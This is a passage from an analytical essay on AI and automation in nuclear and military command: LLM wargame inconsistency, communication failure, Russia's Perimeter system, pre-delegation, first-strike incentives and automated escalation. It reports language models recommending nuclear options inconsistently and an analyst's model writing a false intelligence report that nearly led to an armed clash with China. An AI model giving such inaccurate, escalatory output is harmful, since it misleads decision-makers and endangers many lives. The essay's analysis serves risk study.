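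Fixed answer menus also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. They then mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Such advice is common in real crises, but the main benchmark did not allow it.

The benchmark provides direct evidence about reliability, because measuring a model's consistency does not require knowing the right answer. All five of a model's runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

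These figures imply a minimum error rate. Suppose that each prompt has exactly one best answer. If the runs split four to one, at least one answer in five is wrong, and if no more than three agree, at least two in five are wrong. At least four runs agreed on 67% of prompts, so four agreed on 24% and three or fewer on 33%. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least

0.24 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.4 ≈ 18%

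The true share could be much higher, because five identical answers can all be wrong. Some of the variation is harmless if several options are equally good, but an officer who asked only once would not know the model might have recommended something else.

Agreement across five runs is also weak evidence that a model is consistent. By the method used earlier for clean tests, a model that gives the same answer five times could still answer differently up to 45% of the time. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 300 identical answers, and the result would still apply only to that wording and that version of the model.

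### A deadline in the prompt and a real shortage of time

Payne set deadlines in turns rather than seconds, and a model went through the same three steps on the last turn as on the first. Jensen and colleagues did not vary computing time either, since they limited every answer to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Neither study shows whether a model gives worse advice when it has less time to compute.

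Researchers could test whether a stated deadline or reduced computation changes a model's answers by running the same scenario with and without a deadline in the prompt, and with a large or small token limit. If adding the deadline changed the answers while the token limit stayed the same, the wording would be the cause. Less consistent answers under a smaller limit would be due to the reduced computation.

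People may not have time to check a model's reasoning before a decision is due. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per model per turn. At 240 words a minute, an officer would need about five minutes to read one model's reasoning for one turn. The leader in the earlier example of a submarine-launched missile had two minutes to decide. The officer could read a short summary in that time, but would have to trust that it left out nothing important.

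With enough computers, a command centre could check a model's recommendation in almost no extra time by running the same question 300 times at once and showing officers how far the answers differed. This would expose an unstable recommendation before anyone acted on it, but not a false report in the prompt or a bias from training, because all 300 runs would share it.

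## Acting when communications fail

Most of the checks described so far need a working communications link. Without one, an officer cannot compare satellite data with radar data, call another ship or cancel an order. Armies attack each other's communications early in a war, so someone has to decide beforehand what a weapon or its crew will do if the link fails.

### What a damaged link does to an order

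Jamming works best close to the receiver, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. At the receiver,

jamming ÷ signal = (Pⱼ ÷ Pₛ) × (dₛ ÷ dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and the sender, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the receiver. A drone that is 10 km from its operator and 500 metres from an equally powerful jammer receives the jamming 400 times more strongly than its instructions. Links therefore tend to fail near the target. Senders can get through weaker jamming by transmitting more slowly or repeating themselves, but then the message arrives late.

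Hackers can delay, delete or alter messages. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. It also cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which kept running on their last settings. Slower channels often still work after a satellite is lost, so a headquarters may be able to send a short text but no images. A bomb can destroy the transmitter and kill the person with the authority to use it.

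When an order arrives damaged, the crew must choose between the two halves of the always/never rule. Suppose an order carries a code of six letters or digits, and interference garbles each character 5% of the time. If the crew insists on a perfect match, it will reject 26% of genuine orders. If it allows one wrong character, it will reject only 3%, but a random guess becomes 211 times more likely to pass. A guess would still succeed only about once in ten million tries, but an enemy who has stolen part of the code would have better odds. Sending the order over three independent paths is better, because the chance that all three copies arrive damaged is about 2% and the crew can still insist on a perfect match.

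### Four responses to silence

A weapon or its crew can stop, wait, continue with the last order, or act on authority given in advance. The effects of each response vary widely between systems.

| Response | Attack drone | Missile submarine | National command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Flies home or lands, and the target survives | Does not fire, even if its country has been destroyed | Allows no launch without a new order, so killing the leaders could prevent retaliation |
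| Wait | Circles until its battery runs low | Stays hidden for weeks | Has minutes if it relies on missiles in silos, much longer if it relies on submarines |
| Continue the last order | Attacks the target its operator chose | Continues its patrol, or fires at a time already ordered | Keeps forces on alert, perhaps after the crisis has ended |
| Use advance authority | Searches for a target that fits its instructions | The captain follows sealed instructions | A surviving commander may order retaliation |

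Waiting is the safest choice for a submarine because delay does little harm, but a small drone can wait only a few minutes. Following the last order works well if the order is recent, but following an old one could mean attacking a convoy that has since surrendered.

### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts the link between drones and their operators. Many small attack drones now carry software for the last part of the flight. The operator selects a target on the video, and the software follows its image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar (2025) wrote that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do what had previously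 taken eight or nine.

Those numbers are consistent. If each drone without the software has a 15% chance of success and the failures are independent, it takes between eight and nine of them to match the 75% chance of one drone with it. But the numbers probably come largely from people who build or use the drones. A hit rate also does not show how often the software hit the wrong object.

The machine's judgement here is narrow, because a person has already chosen the target and the software only has to check that it is still tracking the same object. A drone travelling at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies for another 20 seconds before reaching it. During that time the tracker could switch to a similar vehicle nearby, and the operator could not call off the attack if civilians appeared.

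Software that looks for its own target after losing contact has much more to judge. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. This is an enemy's description of a captured weapon and does not show how often the drone used this function or how well it worked.

Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets the operator see the target and change course until the last moment.

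### How much silence proves

A nuclear command post could also treat silence as a sign of attack. Suppose that a conventional war is under way and its officers think there is a 5% chance that the enemy has just begun a nuclear attack. A nuclear attack would cut their link to the capital 90% of the time, while the conventional war alone would cut it 60% of the time. If the link goes dead, the probability of a nuclear attack is

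(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 7%

Suppose that programmers wrote the rule for peacetime, when the link fails only 1% of the time without a nuclear attack. Replacing 0.60 with 0.01 gives an 83% probability of a nuclear attack. The rule would make an attack seem very likely because it ignored the jammers and conventional bombs that had probably cut the link.

A working link is stronger evidence against an attack than a dead link is for one. If the capital still answers, the probability of attack falls from 5% to 1.3%. Each dead link multiplies the odds of attack by only 1.5, so even if the links failed independently, 13 of them would have to fail to raise the probability from 5% to above 90%.

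Communication links that seem separate may fail together. In *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser describes a night in November 1961 when Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Bomber crews prepared to take off. An American bomber circling near Thule then reported that the base was unharmed. All the lines ran through one telephone relay station in Colorado, where a switch had failed.

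The bomber's report settled the question because it did not depend on the telephone lines. A sensor that detects nuclear explosions can do the same. If such a sensor reports 99% of nuclear attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 cases without an attack, its report would raise the probability of an attack from the original 5% to about 98%. A dead link would then add less than one percentage point. A well-designed system should therefore use silence to help establish who may decide, and other evidence to establish whether an attack has happened.

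### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built its command system roughly along these lines. Podvig (2025) reconstructs the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer calls the political and military leaders, who can send a "preliminary command" that opens the channels for an order.

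The preliminary command does not launch anything, so leaders can send it on evidence that would be too weak to justify a launch. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders are alive, they decide whether to retaliate. If not, a reserve command post can give the order, but only if it has detected explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

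Perimeter is one of the channels that can carry this order. It launches rockets that broadcast the order as they fly over the country, and surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system. Horowitz and many others use the name for the whole arrangement, not just the rockets, which is one reason accounts differ so much on how automatic it is.

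RAND, an American research institute, describes the system popularly called "Dead Hand" as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders. Under that description, an officer in a bunker could still give the order. Khodorkovsky (2026), an exiled Russian opposition figure, writes in his commentary *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* that, according to Yarynich, people in the bunker kept the final decision.

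Some Soviet officials wanted to go further. In a 1985 memorandum, the Communist Party official Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), concluded that the Soviet Union never built it. But Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) says the ability to work automatically already existed in the 1980s. He now seems to think the equipment could have worked this way but the leadership never used it that way.

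The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), based on a joint investigation with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. The three searched about 2.5 million documents and public records for signs of a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, construction picked up in 2018, and a Russian colonel wrote that the post went on combat duty in 2023.

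The construction is well documented, but "reactivated" is probably wrong. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. Podvig adds that the mountain post is one of several reserve posts, and that a chronology on a poster from the unit shows it had been operating for some time.

It is harder to know how much the upgrade changed. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on it, wrote that the system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, a person makes the final decision. In automatic mode, the leadership activates the system, which can then order retaliation by itself once its conditions are met. Khalin was describing what the system can do, which does not show that Russia keeps it in automatic mode.

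Khodorkovsky considers the difference between the modes enormous, because a person can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig thinks it matters less at a reserve post, because an officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on exercises little judgement. Podvig worries more about automation in assessing early-warning data and issuing the preliminary command.

An incident from the 1970s supports both of them. The missile forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. People caught a mistake that a machine would have acted on, but they caught it at the early stage that concerns Podvig. An officer in a sealed bunker after real explosions would have far less information to check the signal against.

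### British letters and American pre-delegation

Britain always has one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol. Only the prime minister, or a deputy named in a crisis, can order a launch. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), an account by a retired admiral who helped to manage the system, describes what happens if an attack kills everyone with that authority. Each new prime minister writes a letter to every submarine captain. A captain may open it only after completing a long series of checks and concluding that a devastating strike has probably destroyed the government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This check is sensible because a working broadcast is better evidence of survival than a dead link is of destruction.

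The submarine carries everything needed to fire its missiles, and no electronic lock requires a code from London. The letter therefore limits the captain only if he and his crew obey it. But the captain has little reason to hurry, because the submarine can stay hidden and its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire.

Nobody outside government can check what the prime minister's letters to submarine captains permit. The Guardian reported in 2016 that the options were said to include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining the Americans or using the captain's own judgement. For *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, Pashby (2026) asked the Ministry of Defence for documents that would confirm this. The ministry replied that it had none and that old letters are not kept. The secrecy helps deterrence, since an enemy has to allow for retaliation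 even if the prime minister has forbidden it.

American pre-delegation in the 1950s gave commanders more discretion, and gave it sooner. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the rules President Eisenhower approved. A few senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president or left no time to do so. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor.

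The commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons even to a conventional attack, if Soviet-led forces overwhelmed American troops in West Germany. The rules were stricter for a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Strategic Air Command could respond only if it had authenticated that the attack "has in fact occurred" and could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Under the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

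Eisenhower tried to limit who held the authority. He objected that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and said only six or seven top commanders should read the instructions. It seems to have spread anyway. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the US government, later wrote that the link between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of almost every day. The Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority to officers below him, whose links to Hawaii also failed regularly. A lost link did not by itself permit them to fire, but it was one of the conditions, and it was met so often that it was hardly a safeguard. The decision then depended on whether an isolated officer correctly recognised an attack.

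The instructions appear to have continued under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. There is no good public evidence about the present rules.

Of these arrangements, the British one seems the least likely to start a war by mistake, because the letters apply only after a captain has concluded that his government is gone. The American instructions could apply at the start of a confused conventional battle. Letters like the British ones would be much more dangerous in a state whose weapons sat in known silos, because its officers would have to do the checks while missiles were on their way.

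### When conventional and nuclear forces share a link

In a conventional war, an enemy has good reasons to jam or destroy satellites that guide troops and aircraft. If the same satellites carry nuclear orders or warnings, the attack also damages the nuclear system. The American AEHF satellites carry both conventional and nuclear traffic. Shanahan writes that the line between nuclear and other networks is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

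If an enemy attacks a satellite that carries both nuclear and conventional military communications, the owner has to guess why. James Acton calls this sharing of systems "entanglement". In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that a state could mistake a conventional attack on shared systems for preparation for a nuclear strike. The attacker may not know that the satellite carried nuclear communications.

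Separate links for nuclear forces would fail less often, but each failure would be more alarming. In the earlier example, suppose that a dedicated nuclear link fails in only 5% of conventional wars instead of 60%. The chance that the command post loses contact falls from about 62% to 9%, but if the link does go dead, the probability of a nuclear attack is 49% instead of 7%. A government that separates its links would need its own way to check whether an attack has happened. It would also have to tell rivals which satellites to avoid, which would help an enemy who wanted to attack them.

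### Better links and a default to stop

A default-to-stop rule makes a weapon abandon its attack unless it receives permission to continue. American bombers followed a rule like this in the Cold War. Crews could fly towards the Soviet Union on a warning, but had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on. So a false alarm could put bombers in the air without starting a war. But an enemy who jammed the order could send the bombers home.

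The cost to deterrence depends on how likely the links are to survive. If s is the chance that at least one link survives an attack, and q is the chance that forces without orders retaliate anyway, then

chance of retaliation = s + (1 − s) × q

This simplified example assumes that weapons survive and that a leader who can still send an order will retaliate. Under a default-to-stop rule, forces do not retaliate if the communication links fail, so a 90% chance that the links survive means a 90% chance of retaliation. Sealed instructions that an enemy thinks have a 50% chance of ordering retaliation would raise this to only 95%. If the links have a 50% chance of surviving, the same instructions raise the chance of retaliation from 50% to 75%.

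States with fragile communications gain the most from delegating authority in advance. They are also the most likely to lose contact in a conventional war, and their commanders could mistake the silence for a sign of nuclear attack. With more resilient links, leaders would lose contact less often and have less need to delegate.

Gower describes the British requirements: no single point of failure, several transmission paths at once, authentication wherever a person handles the message, and at least one path that can survive a major nuclear attack. Meeting them all is expensive. Even then, the British government may not know whether an order or a cancellation has arrived, because a submarine could reveal its position by replying.

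For most drones, stopping does much less harm, and usually means only that the target survives until the next attempt. Soldiers can still die, though, if the target is a gun firing at them. It makes sense to let a drone finish a short attack on a tank that its operator has already identified. A drone that loses its link while following a vehicle that might be a nuclear missile launcher should stop, because letting a tank escape is far less serious than destroying part of a rival's nuclear force by mistake.

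## How machine error changes the incentive to strike first

A machine's mistake can start a war by raising a false alarm. The risk of such mistakes can also lead to war, because a government that expects its rival's machines to cause an attack by mistake has a reason to attack first.

In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, Schelling explained how such a fear can grow. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

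Fear of a surprise attack needs an initial cause, such as a small advantage in shooting first or a chance that one side will attack by mistake. Schelling considered warning systems that can raise false alarms. With such a system, a government that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival more reason to fear it.

Let e be the chance that either side attacks by mistake when neither is afraid. Suppose that fear adds k times the danger each side sees in the other. The danger q then settles where

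q = e + kq, or q = e ÷ (1 − k)

If e is 1%, the danger is 2% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.9. The value of k depends on what each government thinks it would lose by waiting. A government whose weapons can survive an attack has little reason to react to its rival's nervousness.

### When striking first pays

A slightly different calculation shows when fear would justify an attack. Let q be the chance that the rival strikes first, by choice or by error. L₁ is what a country loses if that happens. L₂ is what it loses if it strikes first itself and the rival retaliates with whatever is left. A country that waits loses L₁ with probability q and otherwise nothing, so striking first pays if

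q × L₁ > L₂, or q > L₂ ÷ L₁

Suppose L₁ is 100. If the rival's submarines would survive and retaliate almost in full, L₂ might be 98, and striking first is the better choice only if the rival is more than 98% likely to attack. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, L₂ might be 30, and the chance of attack needs to exceed only 30%.

Suppose that in a severe crisis the rival's leaders have a 25% chance of choosing to attack. If they don't, a machine's error could still lead to a launch, with probability m. The total chance of an attack is then q = 0.25 + 0.75 × m.

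| Chance of a launch by error (m) | Total chance of attack (q) | Best choice if L₂ = 98 | Best choice if L₂ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | 29% | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 33% | Wait | Strike first |
| 50% | 63% | Wait | Strike first |

When retaliation is doubtful, an error rate of 7% is enough to make striking first advantageous. When retaliation is nearly certain, the error rate would have to exceed 97%. The incentive depends on what the other government believes the error rate to be.

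Some experimental evidence fits the model. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups could hack into their opponent's nuclear command system, which would make retaliation less certain. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. Most did not, which suggests that people need more than a chance to weaken retaliation before they start a nuclear war.

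The model leaves out much of what might keep leaders from striking first. It gives them only two choices, although they could also disperse their forces or telephone the other side. It assumes that they care only about their own country's average loss. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, but did not.

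The model also assumes a mistaken launch is as bad as a deliberate one. If an error typically launched only a few missiles and caused a loss of 20 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting in the table's third row would fall from 32.5 to 26.5, and waiting would again be the better choice. But the model covers only a single crisis. A 2% chance of attack in each of 20 crises adds up to a 33% chance over the rivalry, and a leader who thought that far ahead might want to strike during a calm period.

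### Second-strike confidence and the appeal of automation

Horowitz argues that governments will take dangerous risks with AI mainly when they doubt that their own weapons would survive an attack.

The model supports this up to a point. Suppose that a state's weapons are vulnerable, so that a rival who struck first would lose only 30. In a crisis, the rival sees a 35% chance that the state's leaders will attack, which is enough to justify striking first. The state then installs a system that retaliates automatically even if its leaders are dead, which raises the rival's expected loss from striking first to 60. If the system has a 10% error rate, the rival's estimate of the chance of being attacked, q, rises to 41.5%, but q must now reach 60% to justify striking first.

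The same system would be a bad choice for a state with secure submarines. The state's rival already expects to lose 98, and automation could hardly raise that figure, but the error rate would still be 10%.

A vulnerable state could therefore have sensible reasons to automate. Automating would remove its rival's reason to attack, but one in ten crises in which its leaders chose peace would end in a mistaken launch, so the risk of war may not fall even though the incentive to strike first is weaker.

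The evidence for Horowitz's argument is suggestive but limited. The United States, which trusts its submarines, decided to keep crews in its new B-21 nuclear bomber. Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with secure forces do.

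Russia is an awkward example, however, because it has about as many deployed warheads as the United States. Horowitz suggests that Russia's weaker conventional forces make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which is a different reason from doubt about its second strike. He also suggests that autocrats distrust their soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. North Korea fits both this explanation and the one based on vulnerable weapons, so a democracy with vulnerable weapons or an autocracy with secure ones would be a better test.

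Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, also want more automation, and have called for an automated response system that would work if an attack crippled the country's leadership. Their case is consistent with Horowitz's argument, because they think faster and stealthier weapons have made American retaliation less certain. A government's confidence in its forces is what matters, and it can lose that confidence even if its submarines are as safe as before.

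### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Horowitz describes periods of over-trust and under-trust, then a third stage in which experience brings people's trust into line with a technology's performance. He does not claim that every technology goes through all three, and notes that expectations of DVD players simply rose as the players improved.

Too much trust in AI can make a first strike look better than it is. Suppose a leader sees a 40% chance of attack and believes that AI has found most of the rival's missiles, so that L₂, his loss if he strikes first, is 30. He strikes because he expects to lose 40 if he waits. If the software missed many of the missiles and L₂ is really 70, striking was a much worse choice than waiting, even though there was no false alarm.

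Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report of a case from that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that falsely indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required many further steps after a boarding, but an armed clash with China was a real possibility.

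Trusting software too little also does harm. If officers ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm, they lose the time it could have given them. Horowitz cites the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. Accidents can also lead a military to give up on a useful technology. A little distrust may still be useful in missile warning, because it encourages officers to keep looking for errors.

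The third stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning, because officers never see the software face a real attack.

### What Chinese researchers fear

The Chinese studies that the New York Times reviewed in November 2026 show how the problem looks to a state with fewer weapons. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States has about 1,800 deployed and more in storage. According to Stanciuc, Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the American lead in advanced chips adds to this worry.

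According to UDN, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said China has to assess whether the United States could, in an extreme case, combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Suppose that an attack destroyed 95% of China's warheads and that defences stopped 80% of the rest. Of 620 warheads, 31 would survive the attack and about six would reach their targets. Six nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but L₂ would be much lower. These percentages are invented, and there is no public evidence that the United States could achieve them.

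China would gain little by striking first, because it could not destroy the American submarines at sea, so its L₂ is close to its L₁. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear-weapons laboratory, finds that China still appears to follow its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning the policy if the state's existence were threatened.

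The stronger pressure on China is towards launch on warning. Al Bayan attributes this to American AI, though it is unclear whether the Chinese researchers did. There is better evidence that China is moving in this direction for broader reasons. The Livermore paper judges that China is likely adopting an early-warning counterstrike posture, which would make its forces readier and more likely to survive. An official Chinese document mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response, but the Arms Control Association, an American policy group, points out that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. China also launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in a December 2024 test, which indicates it could fire its silo-based missiles rapidly.

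Launch on warning makes Chinese retaliation more certain, which gives the United States less reason to attack. But it also makes China depend on its warning software, so the United States has more reason to fear a mistaken launch. In the earlier model, L₂ and m both rise. Whether the balance becomes more stable depends on how reliable the software is.

Chinese researchers seem to have paid more attention to missed attacks than to false alarms. Jamestown Foundation's *experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the researchers were mainly concerned with preventing missed attacks. American military analysts had different priorities. The Chinese emphasis is what one would expect from a state that fears for its weapons, since a missed attack could destroy its whole force. Jamestown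 also reports praise for a Chinese missile researcher who removed security measures that slowed command and control. But it adds that Chinese researchers know about the risk of false alarms. Technical papers are also an uncertain guide to what a government will do.

Some Chinese military researchers are worried about their own side's use of AI. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes a 2026 study in which two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. According to Al Bayan, the danger is that leaders make catastrophic decisions in a crisis because of a wrong automated assessment.

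Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar problem with VRYAN, a much simpler program that Soviet intelligence used to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, so its estimates reflected those beliefs. According to an American intelligence review from 1990, this bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

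Even an exaggerated fear of American AI can affect Chinese policy. La Nouvelle Tribune reports the Times' view that this fear could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. A larger arsenal would make Chinese retaliation more certain, but American planners may see it as a reason to look harder for Chinese missiles.

### Why hidden forces may survive anyway

La Nouvelle Tribune also notes that the Times review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones. Horowitz argues that an attacker would then have to track every mobile launcher across a large country, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved.

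If American leaders took 20 minutes to decide on an attack and a submarine's missile took 12 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 km per hour could travel 21 km in that time. If it could drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,400 square kilometres. If the decision took only the 90 seconds that Chinese researchers fear, the area would shrink to about 250 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 km would cover about a ninth of that smaller area. Roads limit where a launcher can go, which helps the attacker, but the attacker would still need several warheads for each launcher or a weapon that could change course in flight.

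An attacker also has to destroy almost every launcher. If each of 50 launchers has a 95% chance of being destroyed and the outcomes are independent, there is only an 8% chance that all 50 will be. But the outcomes may well be correlated. A new decoy could cause the software to misidentify many launchers at once, or the software might find a pattern in how the launchers operate that reveals all their locations.

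Submarines are harder still to find. Horowitz thinks it far from clear that underwater drones could make the oceans transparent, because they must be small, quiet and able to stay at sea for long periods, and communicating under water is difficult. Even monitoring the narrow passages that Chinese and British submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports a Pentagon estimate that China has replaced all its deployed JL-2 submarine missiles with the longer-range JL-3. Its submarines can therefore reach more targets from closer to home, where the Chinese navy can help protect them.

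China's silos are easy to find, but destroying them would take many weapons. There are about 320 new ones, and the Pentagon thinks that more than 100 contain missiles. An attacker who didn't know which were loaded would need 640 warheads to aim two at each silo, more than a third of the American deployed force. If AI could identify the loaded silos, a little over 200 might be enough. China could move the missiles or use decoys to prevent AI from identifying them.

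For now, the case that submarines would survive seems stronger, because an attacker has to solve all these problems at once against an opponent who is trying to hide. Horowitz says this judgement depends on progress in batteries, communications and strike weapons as well as AI, and would be weaker if progress were faster than most experts expect. A government may also start planning for its submarines to be found years before anyone can find them.

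### When automated forces react to each other

Two automated forces can turn a small error into a large one even if neither misidentifies anything afterwards. Suppose each side's software answers every move by the other with one that is 1.5 times as strong, for example by sending more aircraft. After five responses from each side, the latest move is 58 times as strong as the original. If officers take an hour over each response, reaching that point takes ten hours, and someone will probably stop to ask what is going on. If software takes ten seconds over each response, it takes less than two minutes.

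Engineers who tested either program alone would see only a moderate response. The danger comes from the two programs responding to each other, and rivals do not test their military software together. If each program answered with 0.9 times the force used against it, instead of 1.5 times, the exchange would die out by itself.

The best-documented example of this kind of feedback comes from the American stock market. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs a crash that happened in a few minutes. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

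High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. The exchange's computer then halted trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts began to recover.

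Individual shares continued to trade erratically because many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. Some briefly changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Schwartz and Horowitz put the temporary loss at about a trillion dollars. An adversary may have made the disruption worse, since a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted trying to move prices by placing orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much he contributed.

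The crash shows that programs can produce a result nobody wanted while each follows its own rules, but war differs from trading in several ways. An exchange can pause all trading at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas nobody can pause two armies or reverse their attacks. The programs that withdrew from the market made the crash worse, but a weapon that stops firing usually makes a crisis safer. Ships and missiles are also much slower than trades, so people have more time to intervene, except in areas such as air defence and cyberattacks.

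*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players managed a future crisis in East Asia where autonomous weapons were common. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

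This was one game, and the players had to imagine how future machines would behave. It identifies one way a crisis could escalate but does not show how often that would happen. The risk also depends on the number of encounters. Suppose two fleets' automated systems meet 100 times a day, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken shot each time. The chance of at least one such shot is then 10% in a day and 63% in ten days. Most single shots would not start a war, particularly if a person had to approve the reply.

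The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites that a nuclear force depends on and prompt nuclear retaliation. It says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, although India's air force denied hitting a nuclear site. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in that conflict, which lasted only days. Neither side used nuclear weapons, so even serious attacks between nuclear powers do not always lead to nuclear use.

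### Do automated nuclear threats work better?

A government might automate its nuclear weapons to win a dispute, not just to ensure it can retaliate. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction. Strategists compare such a dispute to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system might similarly commit a government to its threat and pressure its opponent to back down.

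Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. All participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In the first study, half read that Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, Western intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

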